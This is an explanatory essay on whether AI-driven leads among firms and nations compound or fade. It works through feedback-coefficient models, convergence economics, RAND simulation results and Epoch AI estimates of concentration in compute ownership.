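# Indicators that distinguish runaway AI-driven divergence from a stabilizing regime

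## What separates runaway divergence from a large but stable gap?

Runaway divergence is a pattern of competition in which a lead causes its own growth. People worry about it in artificial intelligence because better AI could speed up research on the next AI and earn the money for more computing capacity than rivals can afford. In a stabilizing regime, a lead shrinks or settles at a bounded size once outside advantages stop growing. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, points out that imitation and the spread of know-how have historically eroded technological leads. Whether they will do so for advanced AI is an open question.

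Whether divergence will run away or settle into a stable gap is an open question for firms, nations and owners of wealth. Firms compete over the capability of their models, revenue and compute, the computing capacity used to develop and run AI. Nations compete over much the same things, and the United States and China are the pair usually compared. Owners of wealth hold the shares, data centers and land whose returns AI may raise, and a large fortune can grow faster or slower than smaller ones. The answer could differ among the three groups. For example, American AI firms could stay close to each other in capability while the United States pulls away from the rest of the world.

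Most people own no capable AI and will never compete to build it, but they have a stake in which regime holds. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argues that automation would by default move income from workers to the owners of capital. Governments also have an economic motive to look after their citizens, since healthy workers produce more and pay more tax, and that motive weakens if AI companies supply most of the revenue. At the extreme, an actor that kept a monopoly on the best AI and outgrew everyone else for long enough would end up with nearly all resources. Today no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company as much as 1 percent. Only this extreme case requires runaway divergence; wages could fall even with ten evenly matched AI companies. But the regime affects how widely the income is spread, and whether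 a customer or government that dislikes one supplier's terms can switch to another. Hadshar also lists forces that work against concentration, including commercial competition that gives consumers steadily better models.

### One equation for a gap

The log gap measures how far a leader is ahead of a follower in some quantity, such as income or compute. It is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so it is 0 at parity, 0.69 for a twofold lead and 2.30 for a tenfold lead. Logarithms are convenient because the log gap rises each year by the difference between the two growth rates. If the leader's growth rate is about 7 percentage points higher, the log gap rises by about 0.07 a year.

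A single equation is enough to separate the regimes:

yearly change in the gap = *a* + lambda × gap

The first term, *a*, is the outside advantage, which is whatever widens the gap each year regardless of its current size, such as a larger supply of researchers or cheaper electricity. Lambda, the feedback coefficient, measures how much the gap's yearly growth depends on its current size. The equation simplifies one in Sytsma's model of two competing blocs, which also includes channels through deployment and hardware.

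When lambda is negative and there is no outside advantage, the gap shrinks by the same fraction every year. After *t* years it equals the starting gap times *e* to the power lambda × *t*. Its half-life, the time in which the log gap halves, is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the size of lambda. A lambda of -0.14 gives 4.95 years, which is the half-life of about five years that Sytsma uses as an illustration. A twofold lead would then shrink to a lead of 41 percent after five years and 19 percent after ten.

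Growth economists have long used the same arithmetic, and their work shows one possible source of a negative lambda. In *Convergence*, Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1992) calculated how quickly an economy approaches its long-run income when capital has diminishing returns, meaning each extra unit adds less output than the one before. If capital earns 35 percent of income, the half-life of the gap is 5.5 years. If it earns 80 percent, as it might if education and skills count as capital, the half-life is 27 years. Catch-up slows as diminishing returns weaken, and as they disappear the half-life goes to infinity and lambda rises to zero.

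If lambda stays negative but the leader also has a constant outside advantage, *a*, the gap moves toward *a* divided by the absolute value of lambda, where the two terms cancel. With *a* at 0.07 and lambda at -0.14, the gap approaches 0.5, a lead of about 65 percent. A pair that starts at parity covers half the distance to that level in the first five years, while a pair that starts with a tenfold lead sees its gap shrink toward the same level. If the advantage ends, the gap fades as before.

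A stable gap can be very large. If the outside advantage stays at 0.07 and catch-up weakens to a lambda of -0.02, close to the 2 percent a year that Barro and Sala-i-Martin estimated from real economies, the log gap settles at 3.5, which is a 33-fold lead.

When lambda is positive, the log gap grows exponentially, even without any outside advantage. At +0.14 it doubles about every five years. Doubling a log gap squares the ratio behind it, so a twofold lead becomes roughly fourfold after five years, sixteenfold after ten and 256-fold after fifteen. No real gap can grow this way forever, so a positive lambda is best read as describing a limited range of gaps and years. Sytsma notes that if the follower's catch-up strengthens as the gap widens, the divergence levels off at a very large but finite gap.

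The boundary between the two regimes is a lambda of exactly zero. At that value, a constant outside advantage widens the log gap by the same amount every year, without limit. But the lead adds nothing to its own growth, so the widening stops as soon as the advantage ends.

Nobody knows whether lambda is positive or negative for advanced AI. In Sytsma's simulations, lambda for the technology gap ranges from -0.30 (the gap halves every 2.3 years) to 0.50 (it doubles every 1.4 years). The lower end draws on evidence about how fast research loses its value. The upper end comes from scenarios in which AI takes over AI research and only the leader has that AI, and it is based more on assumed fractions than on measurement.

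### Why today's gap does not reveal the regime

In two hypothetical pairs of firms, the leader today has twice the follower's compute and no outside advantage. Lambda is -0.1 in the first pair and +0.1 in the second.

| Years from now | Log gap, lambda -0.1 | Lead | Log gap, lambda +0.1 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 2.0-fold | 0.69 | 2.0-fold |
| 5 | 0.42 | 1.5-fold | 1.14 | 3.1-fold |
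| 10 | 0.25 | 1.3-fold | 1.88 | 6.6-fold |
| 20 | 0.09 | 1.1-fold | 5.12 | 168-fold |

After twenty years, one follower has almost caught up and the other has practically vanished. But any snapshot taken today, whether of market share, compute ratio or ranking, would be identical for the two pairs, so even a precise one cannot show which regime a pair is in. Even a year later, the leads would be 1.9-fold and 2.2-fold, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide.

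Whether the gap is widening does not reliably distinguish the two regimes. The pair that started at parity and drifted up to a 65 percent lead had a widening gap every year, even though its regime was stabilizing. A gap can also shrink under a runaway regime. Suppose lambda is +0.1 and the lead is twofold, but a government gives the follower enough funding to take 0.1 off the log gap each year. Feedback adds 0.069 and the support subtracts 0.1, so the gap shrinks. If the support ends before the follower has drawn level, the lead starts running away again.

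Under runaway divergence, unlike in a stabilizing regime, the gap widens faster as it grows. In the drifting pair, the widening slows from 0.07 a year at parity to 0.035 a year once the gap reaches 0.25.

This is the reason for sorting measurements into two kinds. A level indicator, such as the leader's share of the world's compute or the richest 1 percent's share of wealth, measures how unequal things are at one moment. A feedback indicator measures how a gap's growth responds to the gap itself or to something the gap causes, such as the extra compute that a leader buys with its extra income. Sytsma advises governments to track the intensity of feedback, not just capability milestones. That is good advice, but it is harder to follow than it sounds because companies and statistical offices publish level indicators, so most feedback indicators have to be calculated from a series of level readings.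 In AI, that series is usually short.

### Shrinking dispersion and faster laggards

Economists faced the same problem when they asked whether poor places catch up with rich ones, and they defined catching up in two ways. Sigma convergence means that the dispersion of incomes across a group falls over time, which is a change in a level indicator. Beta convergence means that members with lower starting incomes grow faster. This is a feedback indicator, and it corresponds to a negative lambda in the one-gap equation.

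It would be natural to think that if laggards grow faster, dispersion must fall. It need not, and Young, Higgins and Levy (2008), in *Sigma Convergence versus Beta Convergence*, give a short proof. Let every economy close a share *b* of its distance to a common path each year, and then let chance events push it up or down. The variance of log incomes follows

variance next year = (1 - *b*)² × variance this year + variance of the shocks

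Each year, catch-up shrinks the existing variance and new shocks add to it. The variance settles where the two balance, at the variance of the shocks divided by 1 - (1 - *b*)². With *b* at 2 percent and typical shocks of 3 percent, the standard deviation settles at about 0.15. A group that starts below that, at 0.10 for instance, will spread out for decades, even though its laggards tend to grow faster the whole time. Dispersion cannot keep falling, however, unless laggards are catching up, because if *b* is zero or negative, nothing offsets the shocks and the variance rises every year.

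Differences in long-run income levels produce the same result without any shocks. Suppose two economies have equal incomes, but one is already at its long-run level and the other is far below a higher one. The second grows faster, so a gap opens between them. Economists call it conditional convergence when each economy approaches its own long-run level. It is the many-country counterpart of the gap that settles at *a* divided by the size of lambda.

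The two measures have given opposite results in real data. Young and colleagues followed 3,058 American counties from 1970 to 1998. Poorer counties grew faster, and counties closed between 2 and 7 percent of the distance to their long-run income each year, depending on the method. Yet the standard deviation of log income rose from 0.2728 to 0.2887. Dispersion fell significantly within only two of the fifty states and rose significantly within twenty-four. The shape of the distribution suggested to them that most counties may have been converging while a minority formed a long upper tail. That possibility matters for AI because the worry is that one or two leaders will pull away while the rest converge.

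The divergence was larger among nations. Sala-i-Martin (1996), in *The Classical Approach to Convergence Analysis*, found rising dispersion together with conditional convergence across 110 countries. The tutorial *Beta and Sigma Convergence Across Countries* uses a different sample of 84 countries, in which the variance of log income per person more than doubled from 0.924 in 1960 to 1.918 in 2008, then fell to 1.764 by 2019. Poorer countries in that sample have tended to grow faster than richer ones since 2000, but the variance in 2019 was still nearly twice its 1960 level.

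Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, compared Claude use per working-age person across American states in August and November 2025. The Gini coefficient, a level indicator that equals 0 under perfect equality, fell from 0.37 to 0.32. As a feedback indicator, the company estimated how much of each state's log distance from equal use remained after the three months. The estimates ranged from 76 to 89 percent, which implies that the distance halves in eight to 18 months. The faster estimates probably overstate the convergence, because sampling noise also makes extreme readings move back toward the middle. Anthropic projected roughly equal use across the states in two to five years if the pace held.

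Anthropic (2026) revised the projection to five to nine years, using data from February 2026. Although use of Claude was still becoming more even within one country, it became slightly more concentrated across countries, with the top twenty's share of population-adjusted use rising from 45 to 48 percent. Anthropic also found that people who had used Claude for at least six months got successful results more often, even on the same kinds of task. If they improved through practice, early adoption may reinforce itself, but the earliest adopters may have been more skilled to begin with.

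## Which quantities decide whether a lead compounds or fades?

A single feedback coefficient combines several forces. Rivals copy the leader, customers adopt its AI, and income from those customers pays for more hardware. In the RAND study, Sytsma models these forces separately, which helps identify what to measure. The model has a leader and a follower, each of which can be a country or a bloc of countries. The same equations could describe two firms if revenue replaced national income, though Sytsma chose the parameter values to represent economies.

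### Three gaps that feed one another

The model has three log gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap compares how much a unit of labour produces on each side, whether a person or an AI system does the work. The deployment gap compares how much labour each side has per person, counting AI workers. If the leader runs three AI workers for every human, the follower runs one, and an AI worker produces as much as a human, the leader has four units of labour per person and the follower has two, a log gap of 0.69. The hardware gap compares the chips, data centers and energy supply available for running AI.

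Each gap changes from year to year as follows:

change in technology gap = outside advantage + lambda_x × technology gap + beta × usable deployment gap

change in deployment gap = outside advantage + rho × technology gap + lambda_z × deployment gap - tau × excess of deployment gap over hardware gap

change in hardware gap = outside advantage + mu × income gap + lambda_h × hardware gap

The usable deployment gap is the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap, since a developer learns nothing from AI that has no hardware to run on. The tau term is zero unless the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap.

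| Parameter | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| lambda_x, technology feedback | How much the technology gap's growth depends on its own size | -0.30 to 0.50 |
| lambda_z, deployment feedback | The same for deployment; negative because markets fill up and followers imitate | -0.36 to -0.09 |
| lambda_h, hardware feedback | The same for hardware; negative because rivals build too | -0.37 to -0.10 |
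| beta, learning from deployment | How much wider use improves later AI | 0 to 1 |
| rho, deployment response | How much better AI widens its own use | 0 to 1 |
| mu, reinvestment response | How much faster the leader's hardware grows per unit of income lead | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| tau, bottleneck strength | How hard a lack of hardware pulls deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Outside advantages (one per gap) | Yearly widening that does not depend on any gap | 0 to 1 each |
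| AI productivity | Output of an AI worker relative to a human | 1 to 16 |
| Capital share | Share of income that goes to ordinary capital | 0.3 |
| Depreciation | Share of capital that wears out each year | 0.07 to 0.12 |

Income depends on capital as well as labour. With a capital share of 0.3, the log income gap is 0.3 times the capital gap plus 0.7 times the sum of the technology and deployment gaps. If capital adjusts fast, investors add to the leader's capital until the capital gap equals the sum of the technology and deployment gaps, and the income gap then equals that sum too. If capital adjusts slowly, part of the income gap appears only years later. When hardware is scarce, the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap in these calculations.

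Some of the ranges have better evidence behind them than others. Sytsma based the range for lambda_z on how fast smartphones spread, and the range for lambda_h on how long it takes to build chip factories (2.5 to 6.5 years) and data centers (1.25 to 5.5 years). The low end for mu corresponds to the few tenths of a percent of world output that cloud infrastructure uses today, and the high end to a wartime-style effort of 10 percent. Beta and rho have no historical precedent, so their range is wide, from 0 to 1.

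### How a lead can run away even though rivals copy it

If lambda_x is positive, the technology gap widens itself, and the lead runs away for any values of the other parameters within these ranges. But a lead can also run away when all three lambdas are negative, meaning each gap would fade if it were the only one. This can happen in two ways, depending on whether hardware is plentiful or scarce.

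Suppose hardware is plentiful, and imagine holding the technology gap at 1. The deployment gap gains rho each year and loses a fixed fraction of itself, so it levels off at rho divided by the size of lambda_z. A deployment gap that large adds beta × rho / (size of lambda_z) to the technology gap each year, while imitation takes away an amount equal to the size of lambda_x. The lead grows if the addition is bigger than the loss. Multiplying both sides by the size of lambda_z gives the condition for a runaway deployment loop:

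beta × rho > lambda_x × lambda_z

Both lambdas are negative, so their product is positive.

Now suppose hardware is scarce and capital adjusts fast. The income gap is then the technology gap plus the hardware gap. With the technology gap again held at 1, the hardware gap gains mu × (1 + hardware gap) each year and loses a fraction equal to the size of lambda_h. It levels off at mu divided by (size of lambda_h - mu). Multiplying by beta and comparing with the loss from imitation, as before, gives the condition for a runaway reinvestment loop:

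beta × mu > lambda_x × (lambda_h + mu)

Mu also appears on the right because extra hardware raises income, which buys more hardware. The hardware lead therefore erodes more slowly than it would under lambda_h alone.

Hardware is "scarce" here when the leader's deployment gap exceeds its hardware gap, so a chip shortage that hurt both sides equally would not count as scarcity.

What to measure depends on which of the two conditions applies. Rho and lambda_z matter only while hardware is plentiful. Once hardware sets the limit, the leader cannot serve the extra demand that better AI creates, so the strength of that demand no longer matters, but mu and lambda_h do. Beta appears in both conditions because neither loop could run if wider use of AI did nothing to improve it.

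The speed of capital adjustment matters much less, because slow investment delays the income gap but doesn't prevent it. Slow adjustment doesn't change the reinvestment condition when hardware is plentiful. When hardware is scarce, stability requires some further conditions, but a lead that meets the reinvestment condition still diverges.

### A "stable gap" close to the boundary

In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, labeled "stable gap", all three lambdas are -0.15, beta is 0.2, rho is 0.4 and mu is 0.05. Whether this gap is stable depends on the hardware.

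| | Hardware plentiful | Hardware scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the loop | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |
| Strength of erosion | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | 0.15 × (0.15 - 0.05) = 0.015 |
| Outcome | Diverges | Converges |
| Long-run growth rate of the log gaps | 0.133 a year | -0.022 a year |
| Time to double or halve | Doubles in 5.2 years | Halves in 32 years |

The right-hand column applies. If the three gaps start equal, the deployment gap grows while the hardware gap shrinks, so hardware becomes scarce almost immediately. Only limited hardware prevents runaway growth in this lead.

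The label is a little misleading, since the gap keeps fading, but so slowly that it looks settled over twenty years. If a pair starts with log gaps of 0.25 in both technology and hardware, the leader's income is 1.65 times the other's at the start and still 1.43 times after twenty years.

With everything else unchanged, a small increase in mu, to just above 0.064, would make the lead in this case run away. Sytsma shifted key parameters by 20 percent in each illustrative case and found that the type of path over twenty years almost never changed. But if beta and mu are both 20 percent higher, the loop's strength is 0.0144 against erosion of 0.0135, which puts this case in runaway divergence. The log gap would then take nearly 190 years to double, so close to the boundary the regime can change while the path over twenty years hardly does.

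### What 4,000 simulations found

Sytsma also ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each uncertain parameter uniformly at random from its range. Each run covered twenty years. The leader's outside advantages lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before fading, and capital adjusted either fast or slowly, which gave eight set-ups with 500 runs each.

| Outcome after twenty years | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converging | 844 | 21% |
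| Diverging, income gap below a hundredfold | 1,132 | 28% |
| Diverging, income gap of a hundredfold or more | 2,024 | 51% |

To go from parity to a hundredfold lead in twenty years, the ratio of the two incomes has to grow by about 26 percent every year.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive lambda_x. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the deployment loop alone drove 2. The deployment loop rarely produces a hundredfold gap by itself because deployment tends to outpace hardware, as in the "stable gap" case, and the reinvestment condition then decides the outcome. The count of 1,942 somewhat overstates the role of self-improving technology because it includes runs where the other loops helped. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it, according to Sytsma's own summary of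 the study.

A longer head start made gaps larger but had almost no effect on the regime. With fast capital, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of hundredfold gaps from 46 to 62 percent, while the converging share stayed between 20 and 22 percent. This is inevitable in a linear model, where the coefficients alone determine whether a gap grows. Still, a company's announcement that it is a year ahead doesn't by itself show that its lead will compound.

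The income gap between leader and follower can stay small for decades even when it is diverging. In the 1,132 diverging runs that stayed below a hundredfold, the leader's income after twenty years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's, according to a footnote. That is smaller than the 1.43-fold lead remaining in the "stable gap" example, where the lead is fading.

### How much the results owe to the assumptions

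The share of runs that diverged, 79 percent, depends heavily on the range Sytsma assumed for lambda_x, so it shouldn't be read as the probability of runaway divergence. Sytsma drew lambda_x evenly from -0.30 to 0.50, which made 62.5 percent of the draws positive, and every run with a positive lambda_x diverges automatically. These runs account for about 2,500 of the 3,156 that diverged. Of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative lambda_x, 844 converged and 82 reached a hundredfold gap. Someone who is confident that technology gaps tend to close, and who accepts the rest of the model, should therefore expect convergence in a little over half of cases and a hundredfold gap in about one in twenty.

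The ranges for beta and rho also favour divergence. In the fastest erosion the simulations allow, lambda_x is -0.30 and lambda_z is -0.36, which gives a product of 0.108. If beta and rho are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their product exceeds 0.108 about 65 percent of the time. So with plentiful hardware, most leads would run away even against the strongest catch-up considered. However, nobody has shown that beta and rho are anywhere near that large.

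Sytsma replies that the simulations are a way of exploring deep uncertainty, and that the study neither forecasts dominance nor calls it inevitable. That is a fair defence, but it means the percentages carry little information. The robustness checks help less than they seem to, because they vary the capital share and depreciation, which do not appear in the two conditions for divergence, so the checks were very unlikely to fail. Lowering the capital share to 0.1 changed the proportion of runaway outcomes by less than a percentage point, and widening the range for depreciation made no material difference. Redrawing lambda_x, beta and rho from narrower ranges would have been a harder test.

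The range for mu comes from the share of national output that might go into AI infrastructure, but mu is supposed to measure how much faster the leader's hardware grows for each unit of income lead. In Sytsma's equation for ordinary capital, if two sides save the same share of income, their capital gap moves toward their income gap at the rate of depreciation, no matter how large that share is. If hardware behaves similarly, mu depends largely on how quickly chips need replacing and could exceed the top of the range.

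The equations are also linear, with coefficients that stay fixed for twenty years. Sytsma presents them as a first approximation and acknowledges that beta could rise as AI systems improve and generate more valuable data. A pair could then move from one regime to the other partway through, so its regime at any moment depends on the current value of each parameter.

Another assumption is that AI can replace human labour perfectly. Sytsma relaxes it by making AI an imperfect substitute for people, then calculates how much a 1 percent increase in AI labour adds to total effective labour. Imperfect substitution can lower or raise that figure. If AI does nine times as much work as people, the increase is 0.90 percent under perfect substitution and 0.75 percent with an elasticity of 2 between people and AI. If AI does only a tenth as much work as people, the increase is 0.09 percent under perfect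 substitution and 0.24 percent with an elasticity of 2. A continuing need for human labour would therefore change how strongly deployment affects income, but it would not rule out runaway divergence.

More seriously, the model omits any direct effect of hardware on technology. In the model, hardware helps only by letting the leader deploy more AI and learn from its use, but real developers also use compute for training and experiments. Sytsma left this channel out because it is hard to separate from the others. As a result, someone who measured beta only as what a developer learns from its customers would underestimate the reinvestment loop.

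### Where other models agree and disagree

Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers growth across the whole economy. If AI can do all work, including physical work, output can pay for more labour, which produces more output, so growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. For a small gap between two such economies, lambda is positive and roughly equal to their growth rate. If both are growing at about 30 percent a year, the follower's catch-up has to remove more than 30 percent of the log gap each year to stop the gap from widening.

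Two objections limit the argument. Countries that trade with each other grow as one bloc, so a country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the other three-quarters if they traded among themselves. It would first need more than half. Forethought is most convinced by the objection that laggards can copy what the leader had to discover. The essay tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. By default it would not make that effort. Its AI companies would compete to sell to foreign factories, mines and workers, and much of the new physical capital would end up abroad.

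A single company would find it even harder to outgrow the rest of the world. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on advanced AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. To overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion in that time, its capital would have to double every month. Forethought originally thought this probably wouldn't happen immediately after human-level AI arrived, but a later note calls it more plausible if rapid software progress comes first.

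Sytsma and Forethought agree that economic growth alone could produce dominance, without force, and that the speed of copying is crucial. Forethought thinks ordinary diffusion may well be enough to prevent dominance, but in Sytsma's model a strong enough loop outpaces diffusion. Diffusion may also slow. In the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argues that leaks and spying will drop sharply once AI systems do the research, because no human will then hold the important secrets. If so, lambda_x would rise toward zero just as AI began to speed up its own development.

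The current speed of copying is also in dispute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the capability gap every month. If research speeds are constant, the gap settles at the difference between the leader's and follower's research speeds, divided by the diffusion rate. This equals *a* divided by the size of lambda. Runaway divergence cannot occur in this model because the leader's speed does not depend on its lead. In Gan's illustrative calibration, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap per month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

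Over a year, that rate corresponds to a lambda_x of about -1.3, four times as strong as the fastest erosion in Sytsma's simulations. At that value, the "stable gap" case would converge even with plentiful hardware, since erosion of 0.19 exceeds the loop's 0.08. The comparison is rough, because Gan uses an index of capability rather than the logarithm of productivity and bases the diffusion rate on others' judgments of how far behind the follower is. Still, two economists writing in the same year chose values that lead to opposite answers, which shows that little is known about lambda_x.

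Other researchers study whether AI progress accelerates, which is easy to confuse with whether a lead widens. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the responses along it, much as beta multiplies rho, so one weak response is enough to make the whole loop weak. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares how much each improvement boosts later research with how much harder further progress becomes. It shows that developers who learn from each other can be self-amplifying as a group even if none of them is alone.

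For two identical developers, his equations imply that sharing pushes the field to accelerate and the gap between them to shrink. Suppose progress gets harder at a rate of 1, and each developer gains 0.7 from its own improvements and 0.5 from its rival's. The field accelerates because 0.7 + 0.5 is more than 1, but the gap shrinks because 0.7 - 0.5 is less than 1. The value of lambda_x depends on the part of the benefit that the leader keeps to itself, so AI research could speed up enormously without any lead running away.

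### What one would have to observe

Measuring lambda_x requires choosing a scale, and that choice can determine the result in advance. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any metric with an upper limit, a developer on a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose spending grows exponentially, provided both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. On a test scored from 0 to 100 percent, for example, both developers end up near 100. On metrics without a limit, such as the length of tasks a model can complete, the gap can persist or grow.

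An earlier model from the same group, described in *AI* (2026), a research brief by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, compares a training budget that grows 3.6-fold a year with one fixed at $1,000. The gap in prediction error between the two first widens and then shrinks. A shrinking gap in test scores or prediction error does not show that lambda_x is negative, because the technology gap in Sytsma's equations is a log gap in productivity, which has no upper limit.

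Gaps between developers can also narrow for reasons other than technology spreading from leader to follower. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares developers' new models with the ones they replaced, one capability at a time. Developers improved most where they lagged. But after accounting for how good a developer's old model was, a stronger rival did not predict a stronger new model. Developers may have been fixing their own weak spots, where progress is easier, which would narrow gaps for a while.

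The list below covers firms and nations. Personal wealth depends on different parameters, mainly returns and saving. Most of the listed quantities are hard to isolate because a leader usually has more users, income and compute at once.

| Quantity | What to observe among firms | What to observe among nations |
|---|---|---|
| Technology feedback (lambda_x) | Whether a developer's lead in productivity grows faster when it is larger, and how much of AI's help with research rivals fail to copy | The same for each nation's best AI, including how quickly techniques, staff and open-weight models cross borders |
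| Learning from deployment (beta) | How much a developer's next model improves after a rise in use, with research spending and compute held equal | How much wider use, at home or abroad, improves the AI that a nation develops |
| Deployment response (rho) | How much extra use a developer wins for each unit of capability lead | How much faster AI spreads in the leading nation than in nations that can rent the same models |
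| Deployment feedback (lambda_z) | How quickly a lead in use shrinks between equally capable products | How quickly late-adopting nations close the gap in use |
| Reinvestment response (mu) | How much faster compute grows for each unit of revenue lead, apart from money that investors would have supplied anyway | How much faster national compute grows for each unit of income lead, apart from subsidies |
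| Hardware feedback (lambda_h) | How quickly a compute lead shrinks between firms with equal revenue | How quickly a compute lead shrinks between nations with equal income |
| Hardware scarcity (which condition applies, and tau) | Whether the leader's lead in use exceeds its lead in compute, and whether it rations or turns away customers | Whether chips or electricity hold back the leader's use of AI more than the follower's |
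| Direct effect of compute on technology (missing from the model) | How much extra training and experiments improve a developer's models, with use held equal | The same for a nation's developers taken together |
| Outside advantages | Growth in the lead that would continue at parity, for example from cheaper electricity | The same, for example from export controls or a larger supply of researchers |
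| Speed of capital adjustment (affects timing more than the regime) | The delay between a rise in revenue and new capacity | The delay between a rise in productivity and new investment |

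## What does concentrated ownership of computing power show?

Compute has some of the best public data of the quantities in that table, because many of the companies that make and buy AI chips publish accounts. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses those accounts to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63 percent of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025, where the series ends. Google alone owned about a quarter.

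These percentages are level indicators. The change from 63 to 71 percent is more useful because it shows how fast the gap is widening, but it doesn't measure feedback.

### How Epoch AI works out who owns the chips

Nobody keeps a register of AI chips, so Epoch AI uses each maker's revenue and prices to estimate how many chips it has sold. To add up different models, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. By this measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

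Epoch AI then assigns the chips to owners. It credits Google and Amazon with the chips they design for themselves, and Chinese customers as a group with Huawei's. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company has many customers and rarely names them, but it does disclose that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among companies, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For example, analysts' figures for 2024 gave Meta 11 percent of Nvidia's data center sales. If that figure had stayed the same in 2025, the share of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI boom, so Epoch raised the figure to about 13 percent.

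These estimates could be wrong by several percentage points. In an earlier version of this finding, Epoch AI put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent. The split for 2025 relies on analyst estimates, mostly from 2024. Epoch also counts a chip once its maker books the sale, which can be months before the chip is running in a data center.

Measuring computing power in H100-equivalents can also mislead. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents can therefore differ a lot in what they can do.

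An error that stays the same over time affects the trend less than the level. If analysts always overstate Microsoft's purchases, the five companies' share is too high in both years, but the change from one year to the other is roughly right. The adjustments that Epoch made only for 2025 are a bigger concern because they directly affect the measured rise.

### Five large owners or one very large one

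The top-five share is the sum of the five largest owners' shares. The Herfindahl index is the sum of every owner's squared share, so large owners count for more. It is 1 if one owner has everything and close to 0 if ownership is spread among many small owners. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized owners that would produce the same index value.

The top-five share cannot show one company pulling away from the other four, but the Herfindahl index can. Five equal owners with a combined 71 percent would contribute 0.10 to the index. If one of them held nearly all of the 71 percent, the five would contribute about 0.50.

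The index can be calculated roughly for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google's total, and Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's totals for the other four. The table uses a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. CoreWeave is a cloud company specialising in AI, and SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI.

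| Owner | Million H100-equivalents | Share | Squared share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0% | 0.0625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 0.0306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 0.0156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.3% | 0.0127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0% | 0.0025 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 0.0018 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.55 | 2.8% | 0.0008 |
| Everyone else | 4.35 | 21.8% | 0 to 0.0092 |

The index is between 0.126 and 0.136. The low figure assumes that the remaining owners are all tiny, and the high figure assumes that each is as large as CoreWeave, probably the sixth-largest owner. Ownership is therefore about as concentrated as it would be with seven or eight equal owners, which is far from a monopoly.

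But Google has been gaining on the others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Google's fleet at 1.36 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 4.98 million a year later. The fleet grew 3.7-fold while the world's stock roughly tripled, raising Google's share of the total from about 20 to 25 percent.

### From a level to a rate of growth

The rise from 63 to 71 percent means that the five companies' compute grew faster than everyone else's. They owned 1.70 times as much compute as everyone else combined at the start (63/37) and 2.45 times as much at the end (71/29). The natural log of that ratio rose from 0.53 to 0.90 in seven quarters, a difference in growth rates of about 0.21 a year. If everyone else's compute grew 2.5-fold in a year, the five companies' compute grew about 3.1-fold. Epoch's earlier estimates of 60 percent and two-thirds would give a difference of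 0.16 a year.

So the gap between these owners and everyone else is widening. But feedback requires that larger owners grow faster *because* they are larger, and a single rate of widening fits any regime. The log gap averaged about 0.71 over the period, so each of these combinations gives a widening of about 0.21 a year:

- an outside advantage of 0.21 and a lambda of zero
- no outside advantage and a lambda of +0.29, which is runaway divergence
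- an outside advantage of 0.35 and a lambda of -0.2, which is a stabilizing regime

In principle, the quarterly figures could distinguish the runaway combination from the stabilizing one. Under the runaway combination, the five would have gained about 0.9 percentage points of world compute in the first quarter and 1.3 in the last. Under the stabilizing one, the gains would have shrunk from 1.4 points to 0.9. Detecting this difference requires measuring quarterly changes to within a few tenths of a point, but Epoch's revision changed its estimate of their share by about four points.

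The choice of companies also biases the comparison, because a group chosen for being large at the end of a period will tend to have grown faster than the rest during it. Oracle, for example, is the smallest of the five, but Epoch AI finds that its capital spending has risen about fivefold since before ChatGPT, compared with three- to fourfold for the other four. This growth raised the top-five share even though Oracle was a smaller company catching up with larger ones.

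A better test would follow each owner separately and fit this equation:

log growth of an owner's compute in a year = growth common to all owners that year + the owner's own lasting advantage + lambda × log of its compute at the start of the year

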